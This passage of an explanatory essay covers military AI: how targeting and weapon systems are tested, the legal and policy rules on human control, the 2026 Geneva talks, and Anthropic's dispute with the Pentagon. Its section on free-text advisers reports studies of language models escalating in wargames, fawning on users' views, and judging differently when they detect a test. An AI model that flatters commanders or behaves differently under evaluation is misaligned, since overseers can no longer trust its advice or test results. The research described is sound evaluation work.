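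The same people strongly endorsed the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7 in the four countries in the table. But this sort of principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined (a standardised coefficient of −0.02) and only modestly related to support for the autonomous lethal system (−0.17). The belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of both (0.63 and 0.74). Many people seem to accept the principle but not apply it when they read about a particular weapon.

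The wording may explain part of this, since the survey described a *defence* system that destroys *enemy units* and didn't mention civilians. The six uses also differ in more than lethality and autonomy, so the gaps between their ratings don't reflect only those two factors. Many people gave no rating, and in France only 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous lethal system.

Public opinion can't settle whether such weapons are wrong, because majorities can be mistaken, especially about risks to foreigners. Evidence of public opinion can still be used to correct claims about what most people feel, and the aversion to these weapons looks real but milder than campaigners suggest. Opinion may also bear on whether the weapons are disrespectful, since disrespect depends partly on convention. Spitting on a grave hurts nobody, but it is an insult where people understand it as one. If nearly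 everyone came to see death by machine as an insult, that would be a reason against it, though a weaker one if people later stopped seeing it that way.

Public opinion also has a small role in the law. Where no treaty rule applies, Additional Protocol I still protects people under, among other things, "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about how much this phrase can prohibit, and average ratings near the middle of a scale offer little evidence either way. The survey also left out Ukraine and other active war zones, where people would have to weigh the indignity of being killed by a machine against their own chances of survival.

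## How a system is tested before it is trusted

Tests can justify trust in a system only for the task and conditions they cover. During the Gulf War in February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors traced the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, longer than the army had expected crews to keep one on.

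Testers begin by writing down what a system is for and how people will use it. For software that looks for missile launchers in drone video, the description might cover the types of launcher, the camera, the terrain, the weather and the hours of continuous use. Engineers call this the *operational design domain*.

### The data and the model

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British Ministry of Defence directive better known as JSP 936, requires such a description. It applies to AI across British defence, including recognition software, planning tools and autonomous systems, and separates what staff *must* do from what they *should* do.

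Under JSP 936, developers must keep three separate sets of data. They train the model on one set and use another to decide when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses the third to verify the result. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that the verification data come from a separate collection where possible, so that one group's labelling mistakes are less likely to inflate the score.

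The tests must cover the whole domain, including its edges. If developers built the launcher model for clear weather, testers would also try it in light haze. The tests must also show that a system behaves safely outside its domain. For example, the launcher model might report that it can't classify anything in a picture of thick fog. The ministry suggests that AI that replaces people or older software may have to perform at least as well overall as they did.

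The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a model reached a particular decision. It relies instead on tests of overall performance, so the number of trials matters a great deal, but the directive does not specify it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the launcher software completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. For software that fails 1 per cent of the time, that chance is about 4.9 per cent, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. They can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence, because software that fails once in 200 trials would still have a 22 per cent chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

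Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence is about:

3 / *n*

The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, which gives roughly 2.996 / *n* when *p* is small. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for fewer than one in 10,000, about 30,000. If an army attacked 1,000 targets in a day using a system that had passed 300 trials without a failure, it could still expect nearly ten failures.

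One failure in the 300 trials raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to about 1.6 per cent. Developers can fix the fault, but the repaired version is a new system, so the count starts again. Buyers also need to know about unsuccessful test runs. If 20 companies each offered software that fails 1 per cent of the time, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would complete 300 trials without a failure by luck.

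Testers learn little from repeating nearly the same trial. If they film the same ten vehicles 30 times each, and success depends mostly on the vehicle, they have in effect run only ten trials and can't rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent. The trials also have to match the conditions of the war. Suppose the software fails 0.5 per cent of the time in the desert and 15 per cent of the time in snow. If a fifth of the objects it encounters in the war are in snow and the rest are in the desert, its overall failure rate will be 3.4 per cent, however many desert trials it passed.

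### Systems that learn and enemies that adapt

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop, but *continual learning* systems keep updating after deployment. An article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that a certificate issued for a weapon that uses continual learning may lose its value as the weapon changes. The autonomous drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 did not use continual learning.

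If a weapon retrained itself each night on the day's video, the 300 clean trials would have tested only an earlier version of the model. The updated model might have learned to recognise a new launcher but become worse at recognising buses, a problem engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. JSP 936 requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after an update. If the standard were one failure in 1,000, each nightly update would need about 3,000 clean trials.

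It is more practical to freeze the model in the field, retrain it at a base and release the new version only after testing. The army then adapts more slowly when the enemy changes its camouflage, but it knows which model its soldiers are using.

An enemy can invalidate a test result even if the model never changes, because the rule of three assumes that cases arrive at random. Suppose the software misses launchers only when they have an unusual paint pattern, found on one launcher in 1,000. There is a 74 per cent chance that 300 random trials would never include it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every launcher, and the software would miss nearly all of them. If the weapon is still learning, the enemy could also stage misleading scenes for it to learn from.

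Armies can have people attack the system before the enemy does, as when Marines hid from a detector under a cardboard box. The testers should report how long the attackers spent and what they knew about the system, because if a team gives up after a day, that is little reassurance that the system would withstand an enemy who has a year to try.

### The people and the machine together

Software that passes tests on its own may still perform badly when people use it. Razin and Alexander argue that testers can't assess trust separately from the people who do the trusting, and that assessing it once isn't enough. Researchers have proposed more than 60 ways to measure trust in AI and autonomous systems, which makes it easy to choose one that makes a system look good.

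Testers learn more by comparing how well people do alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. If analysts correctly identify 80 out of 100 vehicles, the software 90 and the two together 85, the software has helped the analysts, but the pair does worse than the software alone. Testers would then need to find out which of the software's correct labels the analysts rejected, and whether they caught its most dangerous mistakes.

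JSP 936 requires projects to involve users in testing, including after a model is retrained. It also calls for training on difficult cases where the team must fall back on other ways of working. Testers can switch the software off halfway through an exercise to see whether the analysts can still do the job.

### The legal review

When states that have joined Additional Protocol I study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies.

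Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They can answer these questions for a rifle mostly from its design, but for an autonomous weapon they need test results that show how often it confuses a tank with a bus in the places where the military will use it. A good review might therefore approve the weapon for attacks on warships in the open sea and rule out its use in a harbour. Approval would not make any particular attack lawful, since the commander still has to consider who is near the target.

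The article leaves several gaps. States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. It is unclear how much a software update must change a weapon before it counts as new, which is a serious problem for weapons that keep learning. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software is a weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that thinks it isn't could review a missile but not the software that proposes its targets. JSP 936 partly closes this gap for Britain by requiring legal advice at the start of every AI project and at later stages where relevant.

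### Limits, monitoring and withdrawal

Under JSP 936, staff rate the ethical risk of each use of AI on a five-step scale from minor to critical. Individual defence organisations can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks need defence-wide oversight, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. A weakness of the scheme is that it assumes the safeguards work as intended. A targeting adviser might count as a severe risk by itself but only a moderate one if an officer checks its output. Less senior people could then approve it, even if the officer's check does very little. The ministry could avoid this by requiring test evidence that the safeguard works before it lowers the rating.

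Armed forces can limit where, when and for what purposes they use an approved system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a formal argument for such limits. Delegating every kind of decision to a machine is rational only if its values match the user's almost perfectly, but delegating one type of decision can be rational with a looser match if the machine knows more or can do more than the user. An army might therefore reasonably let software search video for launchers without letting it rank them for attack.

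JSP 936 requires staff to monitor both the system's performance and the conditions around it at an "appropriate" rate. Suppose analysts check 50 of the launcher system's outputs each day against reliable evidence. They would expect three or four errors a week at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and ten or 11 at 3 per cent. If the rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent, a rule to withdraw the system after eight errors in a week would catch the change in the first week about four times out of five. The rule would also wrongly withdraw a system still failing at 1 per cent in about 3 per cent of weeks. In war, analysts may find it hard to get reliable evidence about 50 objects a day.

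Near misses matter too. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and an unpublished report predicted trouble. The army and its main contractor instead praised the system's success. In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.

If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires staff to take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the right level. It also bars them from adopting AI where the difficulty of testing it leaves too much risk. These rules are strict, but the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it needs are still in development.

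The remaining gaps are practical. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and reports that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the monitoring duty. Britain's pilot facility, the AI Model Arena, tests models in realistic missions and under adversarial conditions. It has no permanent status, and nobody has decided how its results should inform monitoring after a system enters service.

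### When experts disagree about the right answer

Whether a vehicle is a launcher has a right answer, but experts may disagree about which of two badly wounded patients a medic should save when there is time to save only one. When DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment programme, the programme manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional evaluation doesn't work in such cases because it requires people to agree on the right outcome. The programme instead measures *alignment*, here meaning how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a trusted person. Turek (2024) describes the kind of trust relevant to the programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

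Researchers first work out how a person tends to decide. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios, each with several possible decisions labelled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. A model receives a target level for the attribute and has to pick the matching decision. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), Kitware, a company that worked on the programme, describes a version in which a language model scores the options against each attribute and a separate statistical model makes the choice.

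*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers assessed how the participants made decisions, then showed them decisions by algorithms that matched their decision-making closely, matched it badly or had not been aligned at all. Participants trusted the better-matched algorithms more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which means alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned algorithm, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

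The 85 per cent figure shows which algorithm the medics preferred. It doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves, because they had to choose between two algorithms. The study also didn't test whether the aligned algorithm saved more lives.

A close match can even be a fault. The attributes included how far a person favours patients from their own unit and how far they favour patients who were not to blame for what happened. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an algorithm that copied a medic's loyalty to the unit would score well on alignment but break that rule.

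According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the programme's second phase began in April 2025 and moves from triage to cybersecurity. Kitware says DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent. DARPA's *In the Moment* page likewise presents willingness to delegate as the main subject of study. Willingness to delegate is reasonable to study but a poor target for a finished product, because developers could increase it by making a mediocre system more persuasive.

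### Advisers that answer in free text

Maven already includes language models, and a commander can ask one an open question and get several paragraphs back. Testers can't simply count right answers to such questions, because replies worded differently may recommend the same attack, and nearly identical replies may differ on whether to warn civilians first. Researchers have therefore put language models into wargames to see what they recommend.

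In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, play the leaders of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5.

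A human staff may also escalate a crisis, so a model that escalates is not necessarily worse. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models, including GPT-4, with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and some were more aggressive. When a model wrote out a discussion among imaginary players, the players agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

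*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models by October 2026, so these results don't establish how the latest ones would behave. But the results make it hard to blame the earlier findings on GPT-4's weakness. The models may also have been playing to win a game in which no real people die, so testers can't learn from a wargame alone whether the models would give a real commander the same advice.

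A model's advice can also be inconsistent. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-text advice in a military crisis and compared the meaning of the replies. The same model could recommend courses of action with almost nothing in common, and rewording the question without changing its meaning could also change the advice. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, cites this study along with research on how sensitive models are to a question's format.

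Advice also gets worse when information is missing. *WARBENCH* (2026) hid increasing amounts of information about the situation from the models it tested. Most coped at first, but their decisions got much worse once enough was missing. They fell back on the simplest measures available and did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. High levels of contradictory intelligence also caused severe failures in every model. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable devices, started with a poor score of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell to 0.06.

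No published wargame study seems to have directly measured whether an AI military adviser would tell commanders what they want to hear. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that five general-purpose AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, often adjusted their answers to match the user's views. Testers could look for this in a military adviser by presenting 100 crises neutrally, then again with a note that the commander favours an attack. If the model recommended attacking in 30 cases the first time and 55 the second, the commander's opinion would have changed the advice in at least 25 cases, even though the facts were the same.

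Even a careful test may not predict how a model will behave in real use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) concerns models whose judgements change under testing. Testers can reduce this problem by making the questions look like ordinary staff work and by sampling real conversations after the model enters service. They should also repeat and reword each question, and have experts record what each reply recommends without knowing which model wrote it. But no list of test questions can cover everything users might ask a model that gives advice. An army can test a model that only finds and summarises documents far more thoroughly than one that proposes when to attack.

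### The cost of waiting

Testing can delay the use of a better system, and people may die in the meantime. Suppose an army's current methods wrongly kill ten civilians a month and a new system would kill six. If the army tested the new system for six months before using it, 24 more civilians would die than if it had switched immediately. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has in the past, and attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance.

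But nobody knows the figure of six before the test. If the new system would really kill 14 civilians a month, using it at once would cause 24 extra civilian deaths over the same period. An army can shorten the wait by running the new system beside the old one without acting on the new one's output. This also tests it under real conditions. Under the proposed framework, developers would state their claims about a system explicitly and collect evidence for them throughout its life, so that testers don't have to start from nothing at the end.

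Much of the delay comes from awarding contracts rather than from trials. CSIS reports that Britain used to take an average of 6.5 years to award defence contracts worth more than £20 million, and that a fast lane opened in April 2026 aims to do it in three months for software and AI. If it meets that target, the time saved would leave room for several months of testing.

How much testing is enough also depends on what happens without the system. Troops under missile attack may be right to accept a partly tested interceptor if the alternative is no defence. Dhahran can be used to argue for both more testing and faster deployment, because the software was faulty and the corrected version arrived the day after the missile hit.

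## What governments and companies have committed to

Governments can easily change most of the rules that require armed forces to test AI or keep people in charge of it. A treaty binds the states that join it. A defence ministry's directive binds its staff, but a minister can rewrite it. Declarations of principle are not legally binding, though an official who ignores one may have to explain why. A contract with a software company binds both sides only while it lasts.

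### American policy

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff remain responsible for the AI they build and use, and must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. They must be able to audit its methods and data sources, test it for well-defined uses, and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. They mainly concern how the department builds and deploys AI, so it is unclear whether the rule on data sources applies to an old target database that finished software reads, like the one Maven used before the Minab strike.

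The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement before launch, so a human need not approve each attack. The directive bans no type of weapon. Senior officials must approve most new weapons that select their own targets, both before development and before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not govern Maven, because Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons.

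Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the direction of policy without repealing either text. It required the department to use models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in late February, when OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon cited it.

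### What the allies have promised

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. More than 50 states endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. China and Russia were not among them. The declaration also covers decision support, and it is unusual in calling for training to reduce automation bias. A February 2023 draft committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version they endorsed that November left this out.

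Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that "identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement". By June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor, and other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Those requirements are stricter than the 2022 policy, which doesn't specify what kind of involvement suits each context, so ministers could relax the practice considerably without admitting a change of policy.

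| Instrument | Whom it binds | Data | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | Defense Department staff, as policy | Auditable sources, steps against unintended bias | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Defense Department staff, with waivers for some reviews | Sources that relevant staff can audit | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force |
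| NATO principles (2021) | Nobody in law | Steps against bias, including in data sets | Clear human responsibility |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody in law | Auditable sources, steps against unintended bias | Appropriate care, and training against automation bias |
| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Defence ministry staff | Bias mitigation, separate data for training and verification | "Context-appropriate" involvement in weapons |

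None of these texts sets a maximum age for target data, a tolerable error rate or a minimum time for reviewing a target. That is partly sensible, since a missile-defence crew and a planner with a list of buildings need different rules. But without such limits, an officer who approved a target in 86 seconds, from a seven-year-old record, could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement, and nothing in the texts would disprove it.

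Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. In August 2026 it became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military models on battlefield data. This should ease the shortage of real examples, at least for fighting in similar terrain. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses military AI. JSP 936 already requires testing inside the ministry, but the ministry wrote that directive and can change it.

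### China and Russia

China's statements sound more favourable to a ban than American ones, but the ban it has described would cover very little. In 2021 China said that it did not oppose legally binding measures if states first agreed on definitions, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). That year Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but with the note "on use only", which would leave it free to develop the weapons. In a 2022 paper to the Geneva talks, China defined an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that operators could switch off after launch would not count, even if it met the other four criteria.

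China has since avoided taking a clear side. It told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it supported further rules for new technologies and that any mandate for more talks should be acceptable to everyone. A month later it abstained when UN members voted on whether to negotiate.

Russia has been more direct. Its delegate said at the same meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure that armed forces obey the law, but it wants each state to decide what form the control takes, so this position commits it to very little.

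### The Geneva talks and the text of September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty, which has 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2021 the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Australia opposed starting treaty negotiations, and the five-yearly review conference produced only a mandate to continue discussions.

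A group of government experts then spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a list of "elements" that a future agreement might contain. They adopted the list, which is not binding, on 4 September 2026.

It does contain an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, after a decade in which states had failed to agree on one. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Before the final session, the chair explained that the description depended on what a system *is capable of*, regardless of what its designers intended it for, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with those capabilities would therefore fit the description even if an army called it a reconnaissance aircraft.

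The chair also distinguished choosing targets from describing them. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they give the weapon a category, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which of them to attack, it counts as autonomous. On this reading, the drones in Ukraine's September tests would count as autonomous because they had to find a vehicle by themselves, but a last-mile drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot selected would not.

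The December draft also addressed several problems that make such weapons hard to trust. States were to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. A weapon was not to change its mission significantly, including by learning in the field, without human intervention. States were to run realistic tests and take measures against automation bias and bias in data sets.

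Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons from the text. The text still includes a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But users can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, so the deletions remove much of that statement's practical meaning. France said other points were missing and needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing.

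The safeguards against bias may have fared better. Armenia welcomed their inclusion in the draft of 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts does not mention them.

The chair deleted a paragraph of the December draft that had asked states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of war. He told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter for later negotiations. Turkey joined the consensus only after putting on record that the elements created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a treaty.

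Decision-support systems lie largely outside these talks. Maven finds and ranks targets, but an officer orders the attack, so it doesn't meet the description, even if the officer checks very little. Even if every state had accepted the elements as binding law, they would not have covered the preparation of the Minab strike. The NATO principles and the Political Declaration do cover such software, but neither is legally binding.

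### Whether existing law is enough

Every party to the talks agrees that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel argue that this law is sufficient. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which cites Newsweek, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes, whereas a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the states that ratified it. The United States also argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions could help armed forces spare civilians.

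The point about speed is a good one, since the experts took three years to produce a non-binding list. The point about separate rules is weaker because it applies to every arms treaty. In 1995, governments banned blinding lasers under the same convention, even though the law of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering. A ban on some autonomous weapons also doesn't require showing that all of them are indiscriminate.

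The ICRC replies that general rules do not cover some specific dangers. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for two additions, one of which is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

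The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it may be full of commuters again by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank's status is much less likely to change, although children may climb into an abandoned one. Earlier drafts of the elements contained this restriction, but the experts had removed it by the summer.

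At the September meeting, the American delegate conceded part of the ICRC's case, saying that the experts had needed more time to agree on how the existing rules apply to these weapons and on when states should review a modified one. If governments can't agree on what the law requires, commanders can't look it up. This supports more detailed rules, but not necessarily a treaty, since a shared manual could also explain how the law applies. A treaty would matter most when a government wanted to depart from the manual, because other states could accuse it of breaking a legal commitment, and a new minister could not cancel that commitment by issuing a memo.

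### What the November conference decided

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that 163 states voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution is not binding, so voting for it created no legal obligation. Fewer states have backed the more specific step of opening negotiations on legally binding rules. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* cites Human Rights Watch's count of 76.

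The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November for their next review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The main proposals were far apart:

- The Swiss president of the conference proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol.
- Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted the same result in one year.
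- The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding agreement.
- Britain, Germany and France proposed to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would bind, as a campaigner told Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to give the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. This was close to the British, German and French proposal, but some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on "develop" instead.

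Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce an instrument, which is more than earlier mandates required, and they have two years rather than the five that Washington wanted. But the consensus rule still applies, so any government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

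Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the objectors, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but the countries most advanced in these weapons would probably stay out. India, South Korea and South Africa have all warned against splitting the talks in this way. The mine ban led many states to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

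### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also use their terms of sale to restrict what armed forces do with the technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms did not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

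Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon maintained that it would obey the law and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk". This label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems. The Pentagon had never before applied it to an American company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and the label frightened other contractors into reconsidering their dealings with Anthropic. The war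 with Iran began the next day, and US forces kept using Claude in it because the government had allowed six months to phase the model out. It is hard to believe that officials considered Claude a serious danger to military systems while relying on it in a war.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled how far a supplier may restrict a military customer.

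OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The contract allows all lawful uses and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate levels of judgement, that clause may rule out very little. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it, and that the company would supply the model only through the cloud, which makes it hard to build into a weapon.

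The other two suppliers kept less control. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work the same month. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it reportedly signed a classified agreement. The agreement described autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as an unintended use, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

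Even Anthropic's stricter terms allowed most military uses. They did not prohibit using Claude with Maven to work on target lists, as long as people made the final decisions. The company did object to weapons that act by themselves, which are also the focus of the Geneva talks.

### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving such limits to the government starts with accountability, since voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of a software company. A company also doesn't know what a commander knows about a secret operation, and troops can't depend on a tool whose maker might withdraw it in the middle of a battle. If every supplier wrote its own rules, what an army could lawfully do would depend on which software it had bought. Cole and Wilkinson describe a similar fear among British politicians that American technology might come with a "kill switch" that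 someone abroad could use.

On the other side, a company that declines to sell a product for some purpose is not governing anyone. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025 and was free to buy from a competitor when it no longer liked them, as it soon did. The maker also knows things about the product that the customer doesn't. If an aircraft manufacturer set a maximum speed because the wings might fail above it, few people would accuse it of taking over the powers of an elected government. That government also includes Congress, not just the defence secretary. Congress had set no general rule on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, so "any lawful use" left that decision to the department that wanted to use the software.

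Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different grounds. Amodei justified the restriction on autonomous weapons mostly with a claim about reliability, which tests could support or refute and which the company was well placed to make. The restriction on mass surveillance was mostly about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. A software company has no special knowledge of that question, and legislators have a much better claim to decide it. But that does not oblige the company to take part in such surveillance while they decide.

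Refusing in advance is also easier to defend than cutting off a customer during an operation. A ministry that reads a supplier's terms before signing can plan around them, whereas soldiers who lose their software during an attack may die. The government, in turn, has a duty not to punish a company for refusing, because a supplier that fears punishment will be slower to admit what its product can't do.

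Suppliers' limits are a poor substitute for law. A competitor can undercut them, as happened within a day in February 2026, and a company can drop its own limits without anyone else's approval, as Google did with weapons.
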